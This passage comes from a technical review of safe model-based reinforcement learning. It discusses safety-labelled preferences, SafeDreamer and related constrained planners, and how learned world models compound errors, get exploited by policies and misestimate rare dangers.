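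The person then compares pairs of short clips and says whether each one is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one or declares a tie. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the first clip wins because the second is unsafe, and 0.75 if it wins for any other reason, such as covering more distance. If the second clip wins, $\mu$ is 0 if the first is unsafe and 0.25 otherwise. If the clips tie or both are unsafe, $\mu$ is 0.5.

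The reward model learns from these labels through a standard formula for preferences:

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, and training moves the probability towards the label $\mu$. For a label of 0.75, the best fit is a reward gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety labels affect the reward model more strongly during training, but it does not guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

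Judging 500 pairs took about 66 minutes, only four minutes longer than without the safety questions. The trained agent slowed down for bends, and it drove on the grass significantly less than two agents trained on preferences alone ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.02$). It also earned significantly less reward than one of them. A standard learner trained in the real environment earned the most reward but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while training.

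Mistakes in the labels mattered much more when they involved unsafe clips. The researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, and the agent's performance fell only slightly. But when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, the agent failed completely. A second person labelled the same clips and disagreed with the first on only about 2% of the unsafe pairs. An agent trained on the second person's labels never touched the grass in its tests. People may agree less about dangers that are harder to spot than grass.

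Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as completely safe, but that description leaves out collecting the world model's data, which took 600 real episodes and included some deliberately unsafe driving. For physical systems, they suggest milder substitutes for unsafe behaviour, such as having a vehicle stop gently against foam barriers. Unlike the filtered run at the cliff edge, their experiment does not test what happens when the recordings contain no unsafe behaviour.

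The reward model also seems to have learned how dangerous scenes look more than what makes them dangerous. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both.

### When the imagined scene is wrong

A person's judgement is only useful if the scene is reasonably accurate. The two people who labelled clips for DROPJ both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the world model had produced distorted images. Distortions are easy to notice, but a more plausible error can mislead the judge. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an imagined maze in which the agent reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall. A person who has to pick the better clip may choose this one, and the label then rewards the agent for exploiting the model's mistake.

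In RENEW, a judge picks the more realistic of two clips, and the answers are used to correct the world model itself. The method applies the same preference formula, but replaces the predicted reward of each clip with its log-likelihood under the world model. It also concentrates on situations where the models in an ensemble disagree. In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88% to 94–97%. The judge was a program that knew the true maze, so it is not yet known how well people would do. Building a model from nothing also takes many judgements. Without RENEW's selection of uncertain cases, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million labels to match the accuracy that a model reached with a thousand real transitions.

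## Constrained planning and learning in SafeDreamer

The reward models in ReQueST and DROPJ combine danger and task success in a single score, so the size of the danger penalty still determines how much risk the agent accepts. SafeDreamer keeps reward and cost separate, as a CMDP does, even in imagined rollouts. Huang and colleagues built it on DreamerV3. The agent can use its predictions of reward and cost to plan each action just before taking it, or to train a policy in the background.

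### Predicting cost beyond the next few steps

SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to Dreamer. The predictor estimates the cost of a single step, while the cost critic estimates the expected total cost from a state onwards, as Dreamer's original critic does for reward. An imagined rollout covers only 15 steps, so without the cost critic, a robot on course for a collision at step 20 would look safe.

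To estimate the long-run cost $C_t$ from imagined step $t$, SafeDreamer blends the two:

$$C_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-w)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + w\,C_{t+1}\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the predicted cost of the step, $V_c$ is the critic's estimate, and $w = 0.95$ gives most of the weight to the imagined steps. At the end of the rollout, only the critic's estimate is used.

Unsafe steps are rare in the recordings, and giving them more weight in the cost predictor's training seemed to bring costs down faster. The rest of the world model matters too, because a collision can't be predicted from a compact code that leaves out the obstacle. Dreamer normally learns to reconstruct the camera image from this code, and when Huang and colleagues removed that part of the training, the agent's costs did not fall.

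### Planning by the constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a search by repeated sampling. It draws random candidates, keeps the best, and draws new ones near those. Wen and Topcu (2018) adapted it to problems with a limit on expected cost in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. SafeDreamer runs this search in the world model before every real action:

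1. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, it adds 25 sequences from an actor that cares only about reward, which speeds up the search.

2. The world model imagines each sequence and predicts its rewards and costs.

3. Sequences whose predicted cost is within the budget count as safe.

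4. If there are enough safe sequences, the planner ranks them by predicted return and keeps the best. If there are too few, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost and keeps the cheapest, whatever their reward.

5. The planner moves the mean and spread to match the sequences it kept, then draws again. It does this for six rounds.

6. It draws one sequence from the final distribution, and the agent carries out the first action. At the next real step the search begins again.

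When too few sequences are safe, the planner shifts its search towards safer actions, so a later round may find enough safe sequences to start considering reward. If six rounds are not enough, the agent has no separate fallback policy and acts using the lowest-cost plans it found. The sequence drawn in the last step is a new sample, which the planner has not checked against the cost budget.

The budget covers a whole episode of, say, 1,000 steps, but a plan covers only 15. The planner therefore scales up the predicted cost as if the rest of the episode would go the same way:

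$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t < d$$

$L$ is the length of the episode, $H$ the length of the plan and $d$ the budget. Ignoring the slight discount, one predicted contact in 15 steps scales to $1000/15 \approx 67$ over the episode, which exceeds a budget of 25. To meet that budget, the plan's predicted costs must total less than 0.375. With the budget of 2 that Huang and colleagues used, the limit is 0.03. In effect, the planner rejects any plan with a clearly predicted contact, which is much stricter than a limit on average cost.

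The scaling can cause errors in both directions. If a robot would brush against one vase and nothing else, its plan fails even though the true cost is only 1. A plan can also pass when the robot will hit a pillar in 20 steps, because the predicted cost for the next 15 steps is 0. The cost critic is meant to account for later collisions, but Huang and colleagues left it out of this check because its estimates can be wrong.

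SafeDreamer uses a nonzero cost budget because its cost predictor rarely outputs exactly zero, even in a completely safe state. If the budget were zero, every plan could exceed it, and the planner would then never optimize for reward.

### A price on cost

The check on 15 imagined steps misses costs that come later. SafeDreamer's other variants therefore also put a price on cost. They use the Lagrangian method, a standard way to turn a constrained problem into one without constraints:

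$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The policy is trained to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The multiplier rises when cost is over budget and falls when cost is under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose the delivery robot's wide, middle and edge routes earn rewards of 6, 8 and 10, and the probabilities of a fall are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2. With a penalty of 10 per fall, the edge route is best, with $10 - 2 = 8$, against 7.6 for the middle route and 5.9 for the wide one. Its fall risk exceeds the budget of 0.05, so the penalty increases. Above 12.5 the middle route is best, and its risk is within the budget. Above about 67 the robot would take the wide route, giving up reward even though the middle route is already safe enough. The penalty may take time to settle, and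 until then the robot may be on the wrong route.

SafeDreamer has three variants. OSRP stands for online safety-reward planning, BSRP for background safety-reward planning, and "Lag" for the Lagrangian method.

| Variant | How it chooses real actions | How it limits cost | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans each one | Budget check on imagined sequences | More reward than BSRP-Lag among moving obstacles |
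| OSRP-Lag | Plans each one | Budget check and a price on long-run cost | More cautious than OSRP on a crowded course |
| BSRP-Lag | Uses a trained actor, without planning | A price on cost while the actor trains in imagination | Pushing a box |

OSRP-Lag changes how the planner ranks the sequences that pass the budget check. It subtracts a penalty from each predicted return, equal to the predicted long-run cost, including the critic's estimate, multiplied by a weight. After every real episode, a feedback rule adjusts the weight based on the difference between the agent's actual cost and the budget. The weight starts at zero and has a ceiling of 0.1, which it reaches as soon as an episode exceeds the budget by one unit.

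BSRP-Lag trains its actor on 15-step imagined rollouts that start from stored observations. The actor learns to raise predicted return and lower predicted cost, then acts without any search, which suits tasks that need quick decisions. It uses a version of the method called the augmented Lagrangian, which updates the price from imagined costs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

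Here $\hat C$ is the predicted cost. The factor $\mu$ never decreases during training, and it scales an extra penalty proportional to the square of the excess over the cost limit. However, if the cost predictor misses a hazard, $\hat C$ stays low and the Lagrange multiplier does not rise.

In the box-pushing task, the robot's fastest strategy is to wedge its head into a gap in the middle of the box. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the two planning variants had trouble finding it, probably because their sequences were too short and too few. Among moving obstacles, planning has an advantage because it uses the latest positions at every step.

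### Near-zero cost in the finished agent

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching obstacles. In five of the tasks, the agent received only camera images. The researchers ran each experiment five times. After 2 million steps, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent built on the first version of Dreamer, and incurred 94.3% less cost. Its final cost was close to zero.

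The robot starts clear of all obstacles, so it could achieve zero cost by standing still. SafeDreamer's result is impressive because, in two of the tasks, it also earned as much reward as the ordinary Dreamer, which ignores cost.

The amount of reward SafeDreamer lost in exchange for safety varied across other environments. In the car-racing game, where each step with a skidding wheel incurred a cost of 1, it reduced the average cost per episode from 580 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a simulated Formula One track, it reduced cost from 56 to 0.43 but lost about a fifth of the reward. In a traffic simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests after 4 million steps of training on the same road. It learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense, but its average cost was still 2.2 per trip, with one unit for each step in which the car had hit something or left the road.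 This average is low if the task allows a budget for such steps, but far too high if any collision would be catastrophic.

One comparison suggests that the cost critic matters. Huang and colleagues gave a planner the true simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were perfect, but no cost critic. The planner still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to the missing critic, since the planner could look only a short way ahead. However, it also examined only 150 sequences per round instead of 500.

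### Safety while SafeDreamer learns

The near-zero figures come from test episodes with learning switched off. Huang and colleagues also write that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the beginning of training, but its design makes that hard to accept. A random policy collects the first data with no check on its actions. The planner then relies on a cost predictor trained on few examples of danger, and the agent supplies more by making real mistakes. In OSRP-Lag, the penalty weight on long-run cost stays at zero until a real episode has exceeded the cost limit.

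In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) report how much cost SafeDreamer can incur during training. They trained it for 5 million steps on position and distance-sensor readings instead of images. In a task where a small car drives to a series of goals, its final cost was 0, but it averaged 12.7 units of cost per thousand steps over all of training, or about 63,500 in total. In a more crowded course with a simpler robot, the final cost was again 0 and the total was about 110,000. Each unit is a mild violation by design, such as a step inside a marked hazard zone. If each had been a serious accident, SafeDreamer would have caused far too many before learning a safe policy.

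SafeDreamer also does not account for the world model's uncertainty. Its planner uses the predictions of a single model, so a plan across familiar ground and a plan through unexplored territory look equally safe if their predicted costs are the same. The small positive budget allows for false alarms from the cost predictor, but does not protect against a collision that the predictor misses.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier planner that did take uncertainty into account and was meant to learn from very few violations. It used an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and chose action sequences based on both that uncertainty and the constraints. Latyshev and colleagues point out that this planner, unlike Dreamer, has no memory of earlier observations, so it does poorly when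 the agent needs to remember something it can no longer see.

### A second test with a different result

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) compared BSRP-Lag with LAMBDA and with its own system, ActSafe, which accounts for possible errors in its model when planning. The tests used camera images and the simplest Safety Gym robot. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both systems on safety and reward, which reverses the earlier result against LAMBDA.

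In their test, Huang and colleagues had lowered LAMBDA's budget from 25 to 2 to match SafeDreamer's, whereas As and colleagues gave every method a budget of 25. Each agent therefore came out ahead at the budget its own developers normally used. As and colleagues also trained for 5 million steps instead of 2 million and fixed the number of network updates per real step. They did this for fairness, but it may have moved SafeDreamer away from settings that suited it. All the agents also had 200,000 initial steps to collect data before safety began to count.

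The world model is a less likely explanation, because SafeDreamer had the newer version of Dreamer's model and ActSafe an older one. It may also matter that each team got the better result for its own work, since Yarden As, the lead author of *ACTSAFE*, had also led LAMBDA's development. Nobody has run the two agents across a range of budgets with equally careful tuning, so the 94.3% reduction does not show that SafeDreamer is generally better than LAMBDA.

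Another experiment by As and colleagues points to a weakness in the Lagrangian method itself. ActSafe normally uses a penalty that rises steeply as cost approaches the budget, which discourages the policy from reaching the limit. When this penalty was replaced with an augmented Lagrangian, the method behind BSRP-Lag, ActSafe failed to stay within its budget during learning, even though both versions began with the same kind of initial data. One would expect this if the Lagrange multiplier reacts mainly to costs that are already too high. The policy trained with the steeper penalty earned slightly less reward.

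The ranking also depended on the robot. With a four-legged robot that is much harder to control, As and colleagues report an advantage over BSRP-Lag only in reward.

### Letting the policy set the standard for the plan

Latyshev and colleagues argue that a fixed cost limit works poorly for a planner that is still learning. If the predicted cost includes the critic's long-run estimate, it starts out very high because the early policy is unsafe, so almost every plan exceeds the limit and the agent hardly explores. If the planner counts only the next few steps, it misses distant hazards and needs an extremely small limit to stay safe, which also greatly reduces reward.

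SPOWL compares each plan with what its own policy would do. It first runs a safe policy, trained with an augmented Lagrangian, in the world model. The policy's average predicted return and cost become the thresholds, and a plan has to be at least as good on both. These thresholds tighten or loosen as the policy changes. Before acting, the agent takes the plan's first action only if the critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost than for the policy's preferred action. Otherwise, it follows the policy.

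SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and relies on its critics beyond that. More than 60% of its actions came from planning. Planning worked well for simple robots and for pushing objects, while the policy was better at controlling the four-legged robot, especially early in training. The results after 5 million steps are below, with SPOWL's figure first and SafeDreamer's second.

| Task | Reward | Final cost per episode | Training cost per 1,000 steps |
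|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, few obstacles | 26.9 / 12.0 | 1.5 / 10.3 | 13.3 / 16.0 |
| Simple robot, many obstacles | 13.7 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 0 | 28.0 / 22.1 |
| Simple robot, moving obstacles | 10.0 / 0.1 | 5.4 / 0.3 | 26.9 / 15.9 |
| Simple robot, pushing a box | 18.7 / 12.5 | 1.8 / 7.3 | 10.3 / 7.1 |
| Car, few obstacles | 31.3 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 0 | 11.3 / 12.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 19.0 / 1.1 | 0.3 / 0 | 28.6 / 26.0 |

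SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer in all six tasks, but it incurred more safety cost during training in four of them. Part of the reason is that SafeDreamer sometimes achieved almost nothing, and an agent that hardly moves rarely violates its constraints. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL violates its constraints early in training and name this as the main problem still to solve. They also tested SPOWL only on sensor readings, whereas Huang and colleagues reported their main results for camera images.

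### One actor for the task and one for danger

SafeDreamer's planner imagines about 3,000 sequences for every real action. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with two trained actors. The control actor maximises reward. The safe actor minimises predicted cost but also learns to resemble the control actor, so that it doesn't stop working on the task. A separate network learns to tell the two actors' choices apart, and the safe actor gets credit when its action looks like one the control actor would have taken.

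Before each real step, Nightmare Dreamer uses its world model to simulate what will happen if the control actor stays in charge. If the total predicted cost exceeds the budget, the safe actor chooses the action instead. MBHI's Blocker works similarly, but MBHI then searches for a safer plan and checks it. Nightmare Dreamer does not simulate what the safe actor will do before handing over control, so the safe actor's action could also be dangerous.

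Oseni and colleagues tested the method with two robots on a task in which a robot moves in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. The agent saw only images. It reached nearly zero cost and learned faster than standard methods without a world model. It trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for the standard methods, and at best overtook them with a twentieth of the experience. The researchers did not compare it with SafeDreamer or any other agent that learns in imagination, so the experiment does not show whether two actors work better than a planner or a single safe actor.

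### Breaking a long task into safe stages

A short imagined rollout helps little when the safe route is long and first leads away from the goal. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (June 2026) address this in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, ITES, has an upper policy that sets an intermediate goal about ten steps ahead and a lower policy that learns to reach it.

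ITES applies safety measures at both levels. A cost classifier steers the intermediate goals away from dangerous areas, and a Lagrange multiplier weights the penalty for the long-run cost of choosing them. The lower policy trains in imagination. The world model simulates it for a random number of steps, and the policy receives a penalty if the resulting state looks unsafe. Gorbov and colleagues found that summing costs over all imagined steps made training less stable. When they removed the upper policy, the lower one could look only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer rollouts, and costs rose considerably.

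In a C-shaped maze, a four-legged robot controlled by ITES reached the goal in 88% of tests, with an average cost of 15.2 against a budget of 25. SafeDreamer had a cost of 13 but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that agents without intermediate goals mostly stayed where they were, which kept their costs low. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, ITES succeeded 42% of the time and SafeDreamer never did. In a larger, harder W-shaped maze, ITES succeeded in 35% of tests, with a cost of 183 against a budget of 200.

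The claim that ITES consistently stays within its budget is less certain than these averages suggest. Its cost in the C-shaped maze was 15.2 ± 17.3, so some runs may have exceeded 25. Its advantage over SafeDreamer on simpler navigation tasks is also hard to interpret. With the car, ITES earned a reward of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, while SafeDreamer earned 6.6 at a cost of 0. The SafeDreamer figures match those Latyshev and colleagues published in 2025, so they probably do not come from a new test with ITES's budget of 40.

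ITES also needs unsafe experience. It first takes 30,000 random steps in the real environment to train the world model and the cost classifier. After those steps, the classifier recognised only 20–30% of the dangerous states in the C-shaped maze. The robot has no wall sensor there, so it can locate walls only by getting too close and incurring the cost.

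## How a learned model misjudges danger

ITES had to keep its imagined rollouts to about ten steps because its world model became unreliable beyond that. This is a common problem, since a world model bases each prediction on the previous one, so a small error at one step carries into the next.

Suppose the model's prediction of a single step is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the environment multiplies any existing error by at most $L$ per step. If the rollout starts from a real state, its error after $H$ steps is at most

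$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

A one-step accuracy that is enough for one task can be useless for another. If the delivery robot's model is off by 1 cm per step and $L = 1.1$, the imagined position could be wrong by about 32 cm after 15 steps and by more than 11 m after 50. With $L = 0.9$, perhaps because a controller keeps steering the robot back to the middle of its lane, the error could never exceed 10 cm.

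Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the true error is usually smaller than the bound. But the bound assumes that the model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ at every imagined state, and a rollout can drift into states with no training data, where the model's error may exceed $\varepsilon$.

### How a policy exploits the model's errors

Errors do more damage once a planner or a learning algorithm chooses between predictions. Suppose a planner compares 500 plans, as SafeDreamer's does in each round, and all are equally good. If the model's estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 3 on average. Budget checks have the same weakness, because a plan that is really over budget passes only if the model underestimates its cost. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the effect is usually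 smaller than in this example. But training a policy repeats the selection many thousands of times, and researchers call the result model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy does equally well. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It does not show that training will find the wrongly ranked policies, or that choosing the wrong one would do much harm.

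A second theorem limits the harm. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any outcome of a single step, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then the model cannot prefer one policy by more than a margin $m$ while reality prefers the other by more than $m$, as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

$$H = \frac{(1+m) + \sqrt{(1-m)^2 + 4m/\delta}}{2}$$

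The formula also works for costs. With a margin of 0.05, the delivery robot's whole budget for falls, and $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee holds only up to a horizon of 2.8 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate extends it to about 23 steps, while Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. The guaranteed horizons assume the worst case, so an actual model may be reliable for much longer, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

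Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, found a large gap between imagined and real reward in DreamerV3. In a maze with very rare rewards, imagined reward averaged 1.50 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.03 in the stored real experience. Some of that experience came from older policies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the agent's return in real tests also stayed below 0.05. When rewards were frequent, the gap almost disappeared.

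In practice, agents do not always exploit errors in the learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging a double pendulum upright. The differences were probably small because the agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

### A policy that collapsed outside its model

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. Imagined episodes lasted 1,400 steps, far longer than Dreamer's. After every update, the policy also played real games against the built-in opponent, so Kieto could compare imagined and real performance.

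In two training runs, the policy repeatedly improved to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Predicted reward, predicted deaths and the model's other internal measures were only weakly correlated with real wins (absolute correlation of at most 0.37). Real kills and deaths fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model predicted too much reward for safe activities, and dying carried a penalty, so avoiding fights looked better in imagination than it was.

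On its original data, the model predicted the right number of falling towers, but in the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times as many as really fell. Retraining on the policy's recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the retrained model won 58.2% of real games, compared with 49.0% for those trained in the original model. Kieto then removed the death penalty and added a penalty for straying too far from the policy with the best real results so far. When the policy played from one side of the map, its win rate rose to 70.2%. It never won from the other side, and neither did the standard opponent when it played against itself.

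Even the retrained model predicted only 42% as many hero deaths as occurred, and the policy took too many risks, with 3.3 deaths for every kill. Kieto suspects the policy became reckless because fights were less deadly in the model, but has not tested this by correcting the death rate and retraining. The project also used about 46,000 real games, most of them to test which policies worked. Running that many trials is practical in a video game, but not for an agent whose failures do real damage.

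### Dangers missing from the data

A model can also be wrong about a danger because it has never seen it. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step, the probability that it never appears in 20,000 steps is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 14\%$$

The event appears twice on average, which is very little to learn from. A predictor that always says the event won't happen would be right 99.99% of the time. Generating more imagined experience does not help, because a model that gives the event zero probability will never generate it.

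The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did when it collected the data. If the delivery robot has mostly taken the wide route, its records may contain hardly any dangerous slides. A new policy that prefers the edge route could make such slides common.

### Overlooked danger and imagined danger

World models learn mostly from places the policy visits, so some mistakes are much more likely to be corrected than others. Suppose the model underestimates how far the delivery robot slides on the edge route. The route looks fast and safe, so the robot takes it and eventually falls. The fall enters the data, and the next version of the model is more accurate.

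Now suppose the model overestimates the slide on the middle route. The robot stays on the wide route and never collects the data that would reveal the error. It keeps earning 6 per trip when it could safely earn 8. An ordinary reinforcement learner might eventually correct the mistake by taking a random action, but a safe agent has to avoid random actions near a suspected edge.

The mistakes that go uncorrected tend to make the agent too cautious. That may be acceptable if a fall only means someone has to pick up the robot. If a fall would be catastrophic, the agent can't rely on accidents to correct its model. To correct a false prediction of danger, the agent has to deliberately approach what it predicts is dangerous, and it can do so safely only if it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

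### Estimating epistemic uncertainty

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outcomes. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. After a single exact measurement, a common version gives the variance at distance $d$ as

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation before any data and $\ell$ sets how far one measurement carries over to other inputs. Suppose someone has measured the robot's braking distance with a 10 kg load, and $\ell$ is 10 kg. The standard deviation is then 0 at 10 kg, about 80% of $\sigma_0$ at 20 kg, and almost 100% at 40 kg. The estimate depends heavily on $\ell$. If the brakes suddenly start to slip at 12 kg, the model will be confident and wrong.

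Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, note that Gaussian processes scale poorly with the amount of data. Larger systems therefore tend to use ensembles of neural networks. Each network predicts both an average outcome $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for the randomness in the world, which splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

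$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \sigma_i^2}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_i}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If five networks predict slides of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 cm, each give or take 5 cm, they agree that the floor is unpredictable. If they predict 5, 15, 20, 30 and 50 cm, each give or take 1 cm, they disagree because they lack data.

A standard imagined rollout picks one network at random for each step. Disagreement between the networks then looks like extra randomness in the world, and it accumulates along the rollout. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Infoprop to separate the two. With a single state variable, each step works as follows:

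1. Infoprop combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the next state, with a variance $V$ for the randomness in the world.

2. It calculates the disagreement $D$, the variance of the networks' average predictions around that estimate.

3. It draws a sample from the ensemble and works out how uncertain the corresponding real state still is. The remaining variance is $VD/(V+D)$.

4. It converts this variance into entropy, a measure of missing information in bits, and adds it to the total for the rollout.

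If $V = 4$ and the networks agree completely, the remaining variance is 0, however random the world is. With the same $V$, it is 2 if $D = 4$ and 3 if $D = 12$. The rollout ends when the entropy of a single step or the total entropy so far exceeds a limit.

### What calibration means

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, nine out of ten 90% intervals for a robot's position should contain the true position. A model can be calibrated on average but poorly calibrated where accuracy matters most. Suppose 890 of a model's 980 intervals on open floor contain the true position, and 10 of its 20 intervals near the edge do. Overall, 90% of its intervals are correct, but only half of those near the edge are.

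Calibration also depends on the policy, as the predictions of falling towers in Kieto's game showed. Ensemble disagreement can be treated as a probability only after someone has compared it with real errors, and that comparison is useful only if it covers the states the agent will visit. Some safety guarantees have a stronger requirement. They need a calibrated model set, which must contain the true dynamics everywhere at once with a stated probability.

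### Stopping or discarding unreliable rollouts

Ending rollouts where models disagree is an older idea than Infoprop. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021), Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner measured how much an ensemble's predictions differed at each step and ended the rollout when the sum of these differences passed a limit. They set the limit by measuring disagreement early in training, over rollouts of a length they considered reasonable.

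Their agent controlled simulated running robots that had to avoid obstacles or stay inside a corridor. In one task, it incurred a total safety cost of 18,000 before it reached a good policy within the cost limit, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for three methods without a model. In the task where its advantage was smallest, its total was 58,000, compared with 100,000 for the best alternative. It stayed within the limit slightly less consistently during training than those methods, but it needed far fewer real steps. Versions of the agent that lengthened their rollouts on a fixed schedule often had trouble estimating long-run value, and some never recovered.

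Zanger and colleagues gave their agent the formula for cost, so it did not have to learn what was dangerous. Their early trials in Safety Gym went badly, and they attributed this to hidden information and strong correlations between the state variables.

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but they can make a planner short-sighted. In their 2026 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues argue for long rollouts within a "certain area", the states and actions for which epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. They support this with a bound on exploitation that depends on the rollout's length and the model's worst error inside the area. With Infoprop, a small robot that balances on a wheel learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. This is good evidence that long rollouts can be accurate enough to learn from, but the experiment did not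 test safety.

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) let every rollout finish and then decide whether to use it. They train five small networks alongside DreamerV3 and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. Because disagreement normally grows with each imagined step, they track its average and standard deviation separately for every step. A state counts as risky if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step. The actor and critic do not learn from a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky.

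In a simulated motorway task, the resulting agent drove 502 m per episode, compared with 391 m for DreamerV3, and earned 27% more reward. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but nearly equal per metre, so the agent drove better without being noticeably safer. It also received an exploration bonus for uncertain states, so the crash figures do not isolate the effect of discarding rollouts.

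The threshold used by Liu and colleagues is also limited because it compares each rollout with other recent ones. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the average, so unless disagreement is rising quickly, most imagined states will pass, however poor the model is. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but is hard to choose. As *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, a strict one throws away useful experience, and a loose one admits states the model cannot predict.

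### When all the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks predicts error well only under certain conditions. Infoprop assumes that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics and that their combined prediction has almost no systematic error wherever the rollout continues.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) compared a learned model of Cart-Pole with the simulator in two slices of the state space, using 6,561 states per slice and 32 actions per state. Every prediction inside the area where the model was certain had a one-step error below 0.01. Many predictions outside it were accurate too, so an agent that stayed inside would avoid some states unnecessarily. The result is encouraging for a simple system, but the initial model needed 30,000 steps of real data. For a simulated walking robot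 with six motors, the researchers needed 4 million.

If the networks cannot represent the real dynamics, more data may make them agree on a wrong answer. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this model inadequacy and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts stopping distance as a linear function of speed. The robot has stopped many times from 0.5 m/s, taking 0.125 m, and from 1 m/s, taking 0.5 m. At 2 m/s, all the networks will predict 1.25 m, but the real distance is 2 m because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

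The models in an ensemble can also all predict that a rare event will never happen, if none of them was trained on an example of one. The loose panel on the platform is a similar case, because every model treats it like the parts of the platform in its training data.

Models that learn from images have a further problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that Dreamer uses, which predicts compact codes instead of measured positions and speeds. They trained it five times on each of four simulated robot tasks, used five additional networks to measure disagreement, and compared 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states.

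When an ordinary ensemble predicted positions and speeds directly, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its members disagreed more, which is a useful warning. Rollouts in the Dreamer-type model tended to drift back to familiar codes, and disagreement then fell even though the imagined movement still differed from the real one. If those codes belonged to successful behaviour, the model also predicted too much reward. Disagreement still measured uncertainty well at individual steps, but not the error that had built up over the rollout. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is qualitative.

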